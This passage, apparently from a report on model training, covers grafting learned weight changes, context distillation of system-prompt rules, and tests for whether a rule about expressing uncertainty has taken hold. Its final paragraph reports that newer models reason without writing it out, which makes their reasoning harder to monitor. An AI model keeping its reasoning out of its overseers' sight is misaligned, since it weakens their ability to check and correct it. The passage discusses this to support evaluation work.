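With grafting, the figure for the Tyrell Corporation was 18%. The grafted models also kept more consistent preferences between options than models trained by the shortcut. The same $\Delta$ worked on versions of a model from several stages of later training, so a developer can learn a change once and reuse it. The developer can also undo the change by leaving out $\Delta$, which restores the previous model exactly.

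In Llama 3.3 70B, grafting produced the intended behaviours much less strongly than direct training did, with an average score of 43 out of 100 compared with 75 (the original model scored 27). Further training on conversations closed nearly all of the gap with direct training. A masked tag before each document, like the one Slocum and colleagues used, also reduced belief in imaginary things, but somewhat weakened the intended behaviours too. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, grafting still helped but avoided only about 37% of the damage to the model's sense of what is real.

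A developer can change a system prompt by editing it, but changing a trained rule requires another training run. With context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present, the developer can first try several wordings of "Say when you are unsure" in the prompt, then train in the one that gives the best results. The prompted behaviour is an imperfect preview of the trained behaviour, because a single change to the weights can only approximate the prompt's effect on every question.

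### Checking whether a rule has taken hold

Researchers can test whether a model follows a rule about expressing doubt by asking it factual questions with known answers and counting the hedges separately for right and wrong answers. The model should hedge much more when it is wrong, and if it hedges equally often in both cases, it has only learned to repeat a phrase.

A developer who puts a rule in the system prompt should check whether the model still follows it in long conversations, when users ask for confident answers, and when the prompt is missing. For a rule taught by training, it is most important to test different topics. A model trained on hedged answers about history might still state drug doses with complete confidence, and testing it on more history questions wouldn't reveal this.

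Context distillation allows another check because it has an explicit target. The developer can ask the original model new questions with the rule in its prompt, ask the trained model the same questions without the rule, and measure how much their answers differ. If the difference is small for history but large for medicine, the trained rule applies less broadly than the prompted one. This comparison doesn't test whether the prompted model followed the rule properly, so the developer still needs to count hedges.

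Reading a model's written reasoning could also help to show whether it considered a rule, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This affects both rules in prompts and rules in weights, but a developer can still test a rule in a prompt by removing it and seeing what changes. A trained rule can't be deleted like this, so unless the developer has kept a copy of the model from before the training, or a separate $\Delta$, it is hard to tell which of the model's habits come from the rule.
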